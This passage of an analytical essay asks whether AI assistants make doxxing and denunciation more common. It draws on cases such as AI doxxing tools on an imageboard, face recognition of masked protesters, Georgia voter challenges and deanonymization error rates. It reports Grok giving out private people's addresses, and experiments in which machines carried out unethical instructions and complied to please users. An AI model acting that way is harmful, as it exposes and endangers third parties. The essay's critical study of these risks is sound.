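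AI supplied only a small part of the list. The list had just over 100 names when Skinner gave the estimate of 20. Ara's *The activist who exposed US immigration agents* attributes about a hundred names to AI, but that may be the total for the whole site. By January 2026 the list had grown to 2,000 names, and a leak then more than tripled it, according to Migrant Insider. Skinner took the leak as a sign of unhappiness inside the government and said the shooting had been "the last straw for many people". People with access to the records seem to have exposed thousands of officers at once, while unmasking officers from videos had produced a few dozen names at most in the project's early months.

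The site has since received millions of views, and The Irish Times (2026) reports that hackers have attacked it and several internet providers have dropped it. ICE argues that such lists endanger officers and their families. Skinner disagrees. He publishes names without addresses or contact details, which in Douglas's terms is deanonymizing the officers but not targeting them, though he concedes that others can find the rest from a name.

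Some Democrats who want officers to identify themselves are uneasy about private groups using face recognition on them. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Ng that officers would be safer if they could get their personal data removed from the internet. He didn't think the law should stop people from identifying officers on duty.

A different group has built tools for exposing private individuals. Antipov describes a far-right imageboard, an anonymous forum whose members coordinate harassment. Researchers at Open Measures found discussions there of at least three AI doxxing tools that had appeared since October 2025. The developers connected existing language models to outside sources of personal data, so that a user could enter a name and get a dossier within minutes. Forum members tried the first tool on real people, and its developer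 added features they suggested. In March 2026 the maker of another tool claimed that it could compile a full dossier from a single request, with almost no human help.

The researchers found finished dossiers on at least four private people, and mentions of the tools on another forum and in a chat group. They withheld the tools' names. Forum members warned that the models mixed people up and invented details. These tools are the closest known equivalent to the agent that Paleka and colleagues built, but their users want to hurt the people they target. Nobody has published a test of the tools' accuracy, and Antipov doesn't describe what happened to the four people.

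In the best-documented American case, a woman lost her job after face recognition identified her at a protest. In January 2025 she attended a rally against Israel in New York with only her eyes showing between a mask and a headscarf. Days later, photos of her whole face were circulating online with her name and employer. ABC News' *Private groups work to identify, report student protesters for possible deportation* traces the identification to NesherAI, a face-recognition tool that the software engineer Eliyahu Hawila built to identify masked protesters. Pro-Israel groups claimed that her employer had fired her. Someone who answered the company's phone said she had not worked there since early that year.

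Hawila also sent protesters' names to groups that wanted them disciplined, fired or deported. One was Betar US, a militant pro-Israel group that gave the Trump administration a list of foreign students and academics to deport. Its spokesman said NesherAI had identified some of them. When Hawila demonstrated the tool for a reporter, he repeatedly had to stop and adjust the code. The tool eventually matched a fully masked protester with publicity photos of a New York artist. Hawila said he would report her to the police for assault, although he was relying only on the software's match, at least in that demonstration.

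In January 2026 Betar settled with New York's attorney general, whose investigation had found that it harassed and threatened Muslim, Arab, Palestinian and Jewish New Yorkers. Betar neither admitted nor denied the findings. JTA's *Militant pro-Israel group Betar US to halt NY operations after settlement* (2026) notes that the group now denied ever using the face recognition it had boasted about. The boast and the denial could both be true in a narrow sense if Hawila ran the software and Betar only received the names.

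It is also unclear how much the list influenced the government. The Boston Globe's *Outside groups claim their lists guide ICE acts* found that the government had targeted seven people on the list, but could not establish whether the list was the reason. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, denied working with Betar. A federal judge nevertheless concluded that one of the group's social media posts had led directly to a protester's detention, according to JTA. The most prominent person on the list was Mahmoud Khalil, a graduate student who had helped lead the protests at Columbia University and could be found without face recognition.

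### Campaigns that relied on people

Most of the names in the government's campaign against student protesters came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website. It has collected the names of pro-Palestinian activists for about a decade and publishes profiles of them, often accusing them of antisemitism. The accounts of its role in the deportations don't mention AI.

In early 2025, ICE set up a "tiger team" to investigate student protesters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *DHS “Tiger Team” Scrutinizing Student Protesters Was Told to Investigate 5,000 Names* identifies the website Canary Mission as the source of the team's 5,000 names. ICE officials described the site's role in court that July, after two academic associations sued over the deportations. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, testified that more than 75% of his unit's deportation referrals began with the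 site. He added that his staff had verified the information independently, according to JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025).

The team wrote between 100 and 200 reports. According to the ABA Journal, the department sent dozens of them to the State Department and recommended revoking each person's visa or green card. Within weeks, masked agents arrested some of these people, including Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University. Her dossier contained her Canary Mission profile and an opinion piece she had co-written for the student newspaper, according to The Tufts Daily's *ICE official confirms use of Canary Mission in Rümeysa Öztürk's arrest* (2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the court ruled in September 2025 that the deportation policy violated the First Amendment, and that the judge issued an order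 against the policy in January 2026.

ICE could presumably have found these people itself, but its investigators testified that nobody had asked them to compile reports on student protesters before 2025. A ready-made list of 5,000 people gave them somewhere to start. As with the FBI's rap sheets, scattered facts became much easier to use once they were collected.

The campaign after Charlie Kirk's killing also depended on volunteers. Reuters' *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025) describes how influencers asked their followers for screenshots and published them, often with the name and phone number of the person's employer. Libs of TikTok, a widely followed conservative account, shared the names and profiles of at least 134 people in a week. Another influencer, Scott Presler, asked for submissions and had more than 2,700 replies a day later. Vice President JD Vance told listeners to Kirk's podcast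 to "call their employer". Reuters doesn't mention any use of AI. Many people had posted under their own names, so the campaign hardly needed it.

The website that claimed nearly 30,000 submissions had published only a few dozen when RNZ (2025) described it. Its organisers renamed themselves the Charlie Kirk Data Foundation and soon claimed to have identified more than 60,000 people, according to Axios' *Thousands flagged online for cheering Charlie Kirk's death* (2025). The company hosting the new site's domain told Salon (2025) that it had removed the site because whoever registered it had given false information. The organisers' numbers are therefore weak evidence. Even if everyone in Reuters' count of 600 punished people had been on the list, they would have made up only about 1% of it.

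In at least five cases, people working without AI blamed someone for a comment that someone else wrote. Exposure by strangers also affected life at home. Julie Strebe, a sheriff's deputy in the small town of Salem, Missouri, lost her job over her posts. Someone put up a hand-drawn sign opposite her house accusing her of supporting the assassination. She installed five cameras and started buying petrol only at night to avoid her neighbours.

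In Russia, strangers denounce one another on a larger scale. Since 2022, a person writing as "Anna Korobkova" has reported people for criticising the war in Ukraine, and claimed 1,397 denunciations in the BBC's *Ukraine war*. Korobkova told the St Petersburg news site Paper that 764 of them dated from the first year of the full-scale invasion, or about two a day, though nobody can verify the total. The anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova, whom Korobkova has denounced seven times, had collected 74 messages by late 2024.

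Most of Korobkova's targets had spoken to the media. Tatiana Chervenko, a Moscow teacher, told the independent channel TV Rain that she was teaching maths instead of the new patriotism classes. Korobkova saw the interview and complained to her employer, the city's education department and the children's rights commissioner. Chervenko lost her job in December 2022. An interview usually reveals the speaker's name and profession along with the offending remark, so a stranger has little left to look up and mainly needs time to watch it and write the complaint.

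Korobkova claimed that the denunciations had led to six dismissals and 15 fines, or about 1.5% of the total. The effect on other people may matter more. In a letter to Paper, Korobkova compared denouncers to submarines, which sank few ships but made the enemy afraid to sail. Arkhipova confirmed that friends of hers had stopped talking to journalists after Korobkova denounced them.

Arkhipova eventually helped to identify the probable author. She and a linguist compared the letters with other texts, partly by counting how often common function words appeared, and BBC journalists found a matching internet address. The evidence pointed to a male historian in Yekaterinburg, who denied writing the letters, according to Meduza's *Anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova and the BBC unmask the historian* (2024). Writing style can evidently help to identify pseudonymous denouncers too.

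Organised groups send even more denunciations. One paper counted 3,915 from the League of the Safe Internet between early 2022 and November 2023. Another group, Direct Actions, publishes its targets' personal data and the text of a complaint for members to send, so members can skip the searching and most of the writing without using an AI assistant.

This activity doesn't necessarily lead to many prosecutions. The news outlet Paper examined 110 political cases in St Petersburg and found only 18 that were known to have started with a denunciation or an official report. Police, prosecutors and security officers had written 12 of them, and ordinary citizens four. The true numbers may be higher because courts often don't disclose how a case began. Some of the citizens' reports had severe consequences. An acquaintance reported Oleg Belousov, an amateur archaeologist, for anti-war comments online,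 and a court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison. People also continue to denounce their neighbours and colleagues. In one trial described in the BBC's *Russia's targeting of 'enemies within' evokes ghosts of the Soviet past*, the key prosecution witness was the defendant's neighbour.

### Why private use would be hard to see

None of these cases shows a private person using a general assistant to find someone and then reporting them to an employer or an authority. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the Grok cases came to light through Grok's public replies. If the user in the Portnoy case had asked in a private chat, only the user and the company would have had a record of the answer. *Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test by journalists in which Grok gave out private people's addresses when asked.

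People who receive a denunciation can seldom tell how the sender got the information. A manager may get an email with an employee's name and a screenshot of an anonymous post. The sender could be a colleague who recognised the writing, a stranger who spent a weekend searching, or someone who asked an AI assistant to identify the author. Historians also have trouble telling how the writers of anonymous letters in the Gestapo's files got their information.

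AI companies can search their own records for misuse, but they see only part of what people do. OpenAI, for example, discovered a Chinese surveillance tool that gathered critical posts from social media. The tool ran on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Nover explains in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that OpenAI noticed it because the developers had used OpenAI's products to fix their code. If they had fixed the code themselves, OpenAI might never have found the tool.

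Police can ask a company for a user's conversations, but they need a reason to suspect that person first. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* describes a cyberstalking case in which the FBI obtained a man's requests to Grok this way. Police would have no reason to ask for the conversations behind a denunciation that breaks no law.

What people say about their own use of AI isn't reliable either. Developers of doxxing tools want to impress other users, and Betar boasted about face recognition, then denied using it. Someone who has used an assistant to find a former partner has good reason to hide it. Mistaken identifications are more likely to become public, because the people misidentified, like the gun shop owner in Missouri, can protest. Someone whom an assistant identified correctly might learn that their employer had received an email, but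 not that an assistant was involved.

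## Would cheaper searching lead to more denunciation?

Nobody can count the denunciations that private chats with assistants have led to. We can still examine what people weigh up before reporting someone, which deterrents AI reduces, and what happened in the past when accusing people became easier.

### A formula for the decision

Suppose that a person reports someone when

*p* × *B* > *S* + *W* + *F*

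Here *p* is the chance that the report has an effect, and *B* is the most the denouncer would pay to see the target punished. *S* is the cost of searching, and *W* is the cost of writing and delivering the report. *F* is the social friction, measured as the payment that would make up for the fear, the shame and the lost friendships. Everything except *p* is in dollars. Kalyvas's rule about retaliation is a special case in which the report is sure to work, searching and writing cost nothing, and *F* is the chance of revenge multiplied by the damage it would do.

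Few people do this calculation before writing to someone's boss. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the same reasoning to explain when people submit requests to public bodies. They note that individuals deviate from it because of stigma and other psychological obstacles, but that it often describes a whole population well. The formula is therefore better for judging whether the number of reports will rise than whether a particular person will send one.

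A neighbour and a stranger might both want to report the same man. For each, *p* × *B* is $60, for example a one-in-five chance of an outcome worth $300. The neighbour already knows who the man is but has to go on living beside him. The stranger has almost nothing to fear but would have to pay an investigator to identify him.

| | *S* | *W* | *F* | Total cost | Reports if *p* × *B* is 60 | Reports if *p* × *B* is 15 |
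|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour without AI | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 | No | No |
| Stranger without AI | 284 | 10 | 5 | 299 | No | No |
| Neighbour with AI | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | No | No |
| Stranger with AI | 16 | 1 | 5 | 22 | Yes | No |

AI changes only the stranger's decision, almost entirely by making the search cheaper. Cheaper searching alone would bring the stranger's cost down to 31, which is low enough for the stranger to report the man, but with cheaper writing alone it would still be 290. In the last column, the receiver is less willing to act, so the chance of success drops from one in five to one in twenty and nobody reports the man, however cheap the search is.

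Only the 284 and the 16 were measured, in the contest between investigators and an AI agent. The other figures are invented to show how the costs interact, and can't be used to predict how many people would report anyone. The measured figures don't fit every stranger either. Before AI, *S* was already well below 284 for anyone happy to spend a few evenings searching, or who only wanted the name of an employer listed on the profile next to the offending post.

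### Strangers gain more than neighbours

AI can tip a decision only when *p* × *B* lies between the new total cost and the old one. In the example, that range runs from 22 to 299 for the stranger but only from 101 to 110 for the neighbour. Different invented numbers would move these limits, but the stranger's range would stay much wider as long as the stranger's main cost was searching and the neighbour's was friction. These costs suggest that AI most helps people who had little to lose and lacked knowledge, but nobody has yet observed this directly.

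Most strangers who read a post wouldn't spend even $22 to see its author punished. But a post that spreads can reach a million people, far more than the few dozen neighbours and colleagues its author may have. If one reader in 100,000 would pay $22 but not $299, cheap searching would add ten reports.

Former partners, dismissed employees and others who have fallen out with someone could already denounce that person with little effort before AI. Easier searching changes little for these accusers unless they want to report something hidden, such as a pseudonymous account.

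AI could also raise the left side of the formula. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that agents can make a submission more convincing and check that nothing relevant is missing. If this doubled the chance of success to two in five, *p* × *B* would rise to 120 and the neighbour would report the man too. The advantage may not last once receivers are used to polished letters.

### Did denouncers ever need to search?

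There is good reason to think that easier searching won't lead to more denunciation. In the Gestapo files, denouncers nearly always knew the people they denounced, so their *S* was already zero and lowering it would not have helped them. Recent campaigns by strangers also seem to support this, since the people who reported Charlie Kirk's critics, and "Anna Korobkova" in Russia, apparently managed without AI.

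The archives can't show whether easier searching would have led to more denunciations, because strangers who cared but couldn't find a name left no file. The recent campaigns are more informative. Many of the targets had spoken or posted under their own names, which made them easy to find, and strangers reported them in large numbers. Evidently some strangers do care enough to report people, at least over politics, when someone else has made the search easy.

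An assistant adds little in such cases. It makes more difference when the target used a pseudonym or the damaging facts were scattered across many sites.

Another objection is that addresses were cheap to buy long before chatbots. People-search sites sell addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names compiled from records, so an angry person who knew a name could often buy the rest. Paleka and colleagues accept that practical obscurity never gave complete protection, since data brokers assembled detailed profiles, face-search services indexed photos, and skilled investigators could identify people from scattered clues. But they argue that these methods needed either specialised datasets and tools or a lot of human work.

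The objection seems right for doxxing that only reveals an address, wherever people-search sites operate, because AI makes an already cheap purchase only slightly cheaper. It is less convincing for denunciation, because an employer or a government office wants to know what the person did, which an address doesn't show. Finding that out used to mean reading through years of posts. A people-search site also needs a name to start from.

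### Six people and 89,000 voter challenges

Two more objections concern the left side of the formula. The first is that willing denouncers and a receptive authority determine how many reports there are. Dörner made a similar argument about Nazi Germany. If *p* is close to zero, no reduction on the other side can make up for it. The second is that attention is scarce. People are busy with their own lives, and hardly anybody would spend ten minutes getting a stranger into trouble, even if an assistant did most of the work.

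The US state of Georgia offers a partial test of both, because accusing people there became much easier with little or no help from chatbots. Residents can challenge another person's right to be on the voter roll. ProPublica reported in 2023 that challengers had typically known something relevant about the voter, such as when someone asked to remove a dead relative. A law passed in 2021, after Donald Trump's supporters disputed the 2020 presidential election, explicitly allowed unlimited challenges against anyone in the same county.

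ProPublica obtained the records of 30 counties, including the 20 largest, and counted about 100,000 voter challenges since the law passed. Six right-wing activists filed about 89,000 of them, and another 12 people filed most of the rest. Frank Schneider, a former chief financial officer, started in March 2022 with a spreadsheet of 13 people registered at post office boxes. He challenged 507 voters in April, nearly 15,800 in October, and more than 31,500 over the whole year.

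A challenge may allege only that a registration is out of date, which isn't a denunciation in the usual sense. But it still names a person to an authority that can take away their registration. Joseph Riggs, one of the 13 people on Schneider's first list, was homeless and used a post office box for his mail. The county removed him from the roll, and he didn't vote in the election that autumn.

The six activists didn't need to know the people they named, because they compared the voter roll with other databases. Some got data from campaign groups, and one used data from Look Ahead America to challenge about 10,500 registrations. Jason Frazier, who filed almost 10,000 challenges in the county that contains most of Atlanta, claimed that about 4,000 people lived at invalid addresses. Most of those addresses had the wrong compass direction after the street name, such as "SE" instead of "NE". Chris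 Ramsey, a teacher whose cancer treatment had weakened his immune system, drove to a crowded hearing to defend his registration against one of Frazier's challenges. The problem was a clerical error in his address that he had already tried to correct, and a neighbour could have confirmed where he lived.

A Georgia doctor then developed software to make the research easier still. OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024) describes the program, Eagle AI, which searches several public databases and produces challenges in volume. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigned against Eagle AI, said it was a simple list-matching tool despite its name, and thought it encouraged amateurs to investigate voters using unreliable information.

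Georgia is strong evidence against the argument from scarce attention. Nearly everyone in the state ignored the new opportunity, which fits that argument, but six people were enough to produce a large number of accusations. When one person can accuse thousands, the total depends much less on how many people care. Schmitz and colleagues make a similar point about vexatious litigants, who file many meritless lawsuits. They think the effort of filing has so far kept such people rare enough for courts to deal with individually, and that AI agents could make them much more common.

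The idea that people denounce more when an authority is receptive holds up better. The 2021 law clarified activists' right to file challenges in bulk, and the disputed election gave them a reason to do so. ProPublica's figures can't separate these influences from the effect of easier research. According to ProPublica, a second law, passed in 2024, would make it easier to use questionable evidence in a challenge. AP's *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed* found that activists challenged more than 63,000 voters between July 1, when that law partly took effect, and October, compared with about 18,000 in the previous 18 months. The monthly rate rose more than fifteenfold, though a presidential election was also approaching.

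The outcomes of the challenges are harder to reconcile with the idea that people report only when the authorities are likely to act. About 11% of the challenges in ProPublica's count succeeded, meaning that officials removed the voter or marked the registration as challenged. In AP's later count, barely 1% did, mostly because counties disregarded the challenges. The activists kept filing despite the tiny *p* in the formula because each additional name took almost no effort, or because they valued the cause so highly, or both.

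They also tried to raise *p*, according to AP, through lawsuits and pressure on the State Election Board to make counties do more. A neighbour with one grudge has no reason to spend months lobbying for stricter enforcement, but someone with a list of thousands does. So when accusations take little effort to make, they can help to create the receptive authority that they depend on.

Social friction didn't stop Frazier, the best-known challenger, either. Someone he had challenged filed a challenge against him in return, because he was registered at the address where he also sold vegetables. Frazier called it "frivolous" and retaliatory, and the board didn't uphold it. County commissioners twice refused to appoint him to the election board. According to AP's *In Georgia, conservatives seek to have voters removed from rolls*, he was still promoting lists of voters for officials to check in June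 2024, which he called "a free service". These informal inquiries didn't require anyone to file a challenge.

The Georgia activists could work cheaply because official databases already contained everything they needed. Investigating 89,000 people at $16 each would have cost about $1.4 million. Nobody keeps a comparable register of people who have said something offensive or cheated on a spouse. Language models could be used to build such a register because they can sort ordinary posts by the opinions they express, which list matching can't do. It is unknown whether private denouncers will do this on a large scale, but a list of names and a standard letter may produce far more accusations than detailed dossiers.

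### Complaints written with AI

There is more evidence about writing becoming easier. People used to need time and some command of official language to write a formal complaint, and an assistant now saves the time and supplies the language. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly describes a hypothetical agent that writes and submits an appeal against a council tax band, at a cost to the user of "one click and about 12p".

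Public bodies in several countries have noticed more of these submissions:

- Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with businesses such as estate agents, rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, according to Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*.
- In Ireland, Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports a similar trend at the privacy regulator.
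- A council in South Wales has seen an increase in complaints about its social services that people probably wrote with AI, as Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, describes.

Nobody knows how much of the growth AI caused. The ombudsman also credits housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights, and the Renters' Rights Act has made more people willing to challenge decisions. A council that sees more letters in AI's style may be hearing from people who would have complained anyway.

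Schmitz and colleagues looked for such surges in 12 countries and found 84 cases in 11 of them. Officials attributed 58 to AI, and news outlets or other outside sources attributed the rest. Ten cases involved complaints and reports to regulators, and the collection also includes American voter challenges. The researchers used a language model to find candidates, and a person checked every case. They included a surge only if someone credible had blamed AI for it, so the collection can't show how common such surges are or prove that AI caused them. Some surges started before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

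In almost all the cases, people seemed to use AI to write the text and then submitted it themselves. This lowers *W* but is little evidence about *S*. A tenant complaining about a letting agent already knows the agent's name and what went wrong, and has little friendship to lose. Suppose *S* is 0, *W* is 10 and *F* is 5 for this tenant. If AI lowers *W* to 1, the total drops from 15 to 6, so a complaint worth 12 to the tenant becomes worth sending. An assistant therefore also helps people who already have the information and have little to lose, even though it finds nothing out for them.

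Even before AI, making reports easier to submit increased reporting. Schmitz and colleagues cite research in which a new app for requesting city services in Boston raised the number of reports by 33%. Requesting a city service usually doesn't involve accusing anyone, so people have little reason to hesitate. An equally convenient way to report a colleague might have a much smaller effect.

The comparison is also limited because denunciation should increase less than claims for money do. Schmitz and colleagues expect the largest surges in services that are both financially attractive and complicated to use, such as court claims and tax returns. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-written claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Someone who reports a stranger's post to an employer isn't paid for it, and the email was never difficult to write.

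Writing with AI can also make complaints longer without increasing their number. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* quotes local government lawyers who say that complaints that used to be two pages long are now often twenty, and that some reach 200. A caseworker for a Labour MP said that AI wrote about half of the emails her office received. Neither observation shows that more people are complaining.

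Comparable counts of accusations sent to employers don't seem to exist, and companies have little reason to publish them. The public figures support the claim that people who already have a complaint are more likely to send it when the writing is easy. We can't tell from them whether people have begun to denounce others they would previously have left alone.

### Letting the assistant do the unpleasant part

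Writing an accusation can be unpleasant as well as laborious, because the writer has to put into words what somebody did and perhaps think about what will happen to them. An assistant that drafts the letter might therefore reduce *F* as well as *W*. In the example, the neighbour would report someone only if *F* fell from 100 to below 59.

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied a related effect in experiments on dishonesty. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people sought more dishonest behaviour from a machine when they could give it a high-level goal or examples to learn from than when they had to specify each action. A vague goal let them benefit from the dishonesty without spelling it out. The machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions.

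A denunciation could involve a similar distance, since a user can ask an assistant for a strong complaint about a colleague without choosing its worst phrases. Asking a friend to write the same letter is riskier because the friend might refuse or tell the colleague. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that discusses the same experiments, predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more to AI, partly because current systems tend to comply to please the user.

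But the experiments are only a partial guide, because they were about dishonesty and a denunciation may be true. Someone who believes reporting a colleague is right doesn't need to hide the act from themselves. Research on punishment would be more relevant, but *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) notes that little is known about AI's role in decisions to punish. A more direct test would give people a real chance to report someone they know, and give only half of them access to an assistant.

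An assistant may also affect the decision before anyone writes a letter. It usually gets only the user's side, and if it replies that the colleague's behaviour sounds unacceptable, a hesitant user could feel justified. Part of the shame of denouncing comes from expecting others to disapprove, so even one approving reply might reduce it. But an assistant could also ask how certain the user is, or suggest speaking to the colleague first. The delegation experiments don't show which kind of reply has the greater effect.

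The fear of retaliation is harder to remove. An assistant can replace the sender's phrasing with standard prose, but the content often reveals who sent it. Only Frau Hof had heard her husband call Hitler a criminal, so he would have known that she reported him even if someone else had written the letter.

Cheap searching could change this indirectly. If the husband had made the same remark on a pseudonymous account that any stranger could link to him for a few dollars, he could not have been sure that his wife reported him. She would have had less to fear, even if she had never searched for anything herself. A tool that mainly helped strangers could therefore also make reporting safer for people close to the target.

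## What happens when more accusations arrive and many are wrong?

When searching and writing become easier, so does accusing the wrong person. How often that happens depends partly on how many targets have left enough information online to be found, which the user usually can't know.

The agent that Lermen and colleagues ran on 338 Hacker News accounts named 67% of the owners correctly and gave a wrong name for about 7% of the accounts. Every owner in that test had a LinkedIn page to find. Suppose someone runs the agent on 1,000 anonymous accounts, and only 100 of the owners can be found online under their real names. At the same rates, the agent names 67 of those 100 people correctly and gets seven wrong. It also gives wrong names for about 67 of the other 900 accounts. The resulting list has 67 right names and 74 wrong ones, so more than half of the people on it have nothing to do with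 the accounts. At these rates, wrong names outnumber right ones whenever fewer than about one owner in nine can be found.

This assumes that the agent guesses wrongly just as often when there is no right answer to find. The rate may be higher. In the test, the agent failed to find the right person for 111 accounts, and for 25 of those (23%) it named somebody else. It can never find the right person when the owner is unfindable, so 23% may be the better estimate for the 900 accounts. But people who are hard to find may also write less about themselves, which could lead the agent to give up more often. It gave only one wrong name for the 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, though it also found fewer of them.

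The table applies these rates to the 1,000 accounts. The last two rows are for the separate matching system, which searches for known people's accounts, so they use an example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have an account.

| Assumption | Right names or matches | Wrong ones | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as the Hacker News test | 67 | 74 | 52% |
| 23% wrong names for unfindable owners | 67 | 210 | 76% |
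| Same rates as the Reddit career test | 25 | 28 | 53% |
| Matching system, set to 90% precision in its own test | 54 | 60 | 53% |
| Matching system, set to 99% precision in its own test | 45 | 5 | 9% |

The agent has no adjustable threshold, but the matching system does, and a stricter setting avoids 55 wrong matches while losing nine right ones. The estimate of five wrong matches is rough because 99% precision in a test of 987 people means only four or five wrong matches. The calculation also assumes, again, that people without an account are no more likely to be wrongly matched.

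Someone trying to identify thousands of people can check matches more carefully than someone trying to identify one. In a test on Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues had a model compare the proposed matches with one another to find the most believable ones. With 99% of the accepted matches correct, this raised the share of people found from about 20% to 38%. This method needs a large batch of targets, so it can't help someone who wants to unmask one particular critic.

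### How a report goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to identify the wrong person with the same name. The resulting report may contain only true facts, but about the wrong person. People mistook a gun shop owner in Missouri for an ICE officer only because he had the same name that a rumour had given the officer.

AI systems can also merge two people or organisations into one. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results, confused two Munich publishers with other companies and linked them to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). A merged profile is harder to recognise as wrong than a namesake's, because part of it fits the target.

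Other reports are out of date. If a target moved away three years ago, strangers who go to the old address will find a family that knows nothing about the quarrel. Opinions go out of date too. *mimeo* (2026), which describes software that compiles experts' public material into files for AI agents, warns that a profile may preserve a position the person has since abandoned or turn a conditional remark into a rule. The software checks quotations against stored copies of the sources, but it has still credited one to the wrong source. Finding the words in a source doesn't prove who said them. This is a serious weakness in a denunciation, which may be little more than a quotation and a name.

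False inferences are probably the hardest mistakes to catch. The dossier agent that wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements did so by inference, and a reader who checked its sources might have found each one quoted correctly. About 3% of the claims in the closely checked dossiers were false, which is a good result for a research tool. But the person reading a dossier usually wants to know one thing, such as whether an employee wrote a particular post, and 300 accurate claims about the employee's education and hobbies don't help if that one is wrong.

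### Why a polished report is convincing

Antipov warns that readers may mistake a detailed, persuasively written dossier for a verified document, and experimental evidence supports this concern. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the extra length didn't improve the answers. The participants were judging answers to exam-style questions, and nobody's job depended on their judgments. A manager assessing an accusation against a colleague might be more careful, or more hurried.

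McIntosh (2026), in *Invisible Trust Markers*, argues that people often trust a document's format and assume somebody has already checked the contents. She cites a CNN report about a US military analyst who asked a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public reports with classified intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Someone noticed the mistake before anyone acted on it, so the case also shows that checking can work when the stakes are obvious.

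Checks fail in less dramatic work. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents. McIntosh mentions, among other examples, a draft South African policy on AI that contained six invented citations. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often officials check properly. But an angry stranger with a dossier has less reason to look for errors than a government department, which has staff and a reputation to protect.

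### Tip lines with more reports than staff

An authority that receives far more reports than it can investigate has to ignore most of them, pick a sample or let software choose. In an invented example, an office can investigate 100 reports a month. It used to receive 100, of which 60 were true, and now receives 1,000, of which 150 are true. If it picks 100 at random, it will investigate about 15 true reports instead of 60, even though it receives more true reports than before.

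| How the office chooses its 100 cases | True reports among them |
|---|---|
| Before the increase, it investigates everything | 60 |
| It picks 100 of the 1,000 at random | 15 |
| Software flags 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, and staff pick 100 of those | 59 |
| The same, but the software flags 40% of false reports because they are better written | 26 |

Sorting software nearly solves the problem in the third row. It helps much less in the fourth, because it relies on signs of quality that an assistant can add to anyone's report. An accusation that would once have looked doubtful, as a rambling letter with no dates, now arrives with headings and a timeline. In both rows, staff never see the 30 true reports that the software failed to flag.

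People sometimes flood reporting systems with false complaints on purpose. In May 2024 Utah's state auditor, John Dougall, opened an online form for complaints under a new law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use in public buildings. Opponents of the law sent in hoaxes. Within about a week Dougall had received more than 10,000 submissions, and he said that none seemed legitimate. In 2021 a Texas anti-abortion group also received false tips through a website it ran for reporting people who broke the state's new abortion law. One opponent wrote a program that submitted them automatically.

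Neither campaign needed a language model, but a model could make the hoaxes much harder to recognise. Officials can delete a complaint about a cartoon character in seconds. They would have to investigate 10,000 plausible, differently worded complaints about real schools before dismissing them, and the people named in them would suffer in the meantime. Hoaxes can therefore protect targets by making a tip line useless, as long as the hoaxers don't name real people and the office doesn't act on unchecked reports.

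Ignoring tips can also be disastrous. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip line that a young man in Florida had guns and talked of killing people. Staff didn't pass the warning to the local office, and the following month he murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland. The FBI said its staff hadn't followed its procedures, so the volume of calls may not have been the cause. Still, few officials would want to defend leaving most tips unread after such a failure.

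US agencies have turned to software to help them handle tips. The Justice Department's inventory of AI uses lists an FBI system that scores incoming tips so that staff read the highest-scoring ones first. The Department of Homeland Security lists a Palantir tool that summarises tips for Immigration and Customs Enforcement and translates those in other languages. In both descriptions a person makes the decision, but that person may see the summary before the tip, or never reach the lowest-scoring tips.

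A summary can also remove the signs of a grudge that a careful reader most needs. In one of Kalyvas's Greek villages, a committee member dismissed a young man's accusations because he knew about the romance behind them. A stranger reading the original letter might still notice that the writer keeps returning to an old quarrel. A three-line summary of the alleged offence would probably leave that out, unless someone had designed the software to report such signs.

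### Employers and crowds

An employer doesn't have to investigate an accusation before acting on it. In nearly every US state, a private company can dismiss a worker for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. Investigating takes a manager's time, while angry emails keep arriving and customers threaten to leave. Dismissing the worker may end the trouble the same afternoon. If the accusation turns out to be false, the dismissed worker bears most of the loss.

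A large number of complaints creates a backlog for a government auditor with a small staff, but it puts pressure on an employer, even if every complaint concerns the same post. The employer may also mistake 500 complaints for 500 pieces of evidence when they amount to one. If people copied the name from the same viral message, or got the same wrong answer from the same assistant, their agreement doesn't make the name more likely to be right.

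In the base-rate example, a government office that received the list of 141 names could ask for proof, find that most of the accusations could not be supported, and stop trusting the sender. If the reports went to 141 different employers instead, each would receive only one and could not know that the sender was wrong about half the time. Some would ask the employee and get a convincing answer, but others would act on the report without asking.

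A crowd has even less reason to check accusations. It doesn't run short of staff time, because each new reader can send a message or make a phone call. Nobody is in charge of withdrawing an accusation, and people who have moved on may never see a correction. The gun shop owner could at least respond in a newspaper, but a nurse or warehouse worker accused by a few hundred strangers may never get a journalist's attention.

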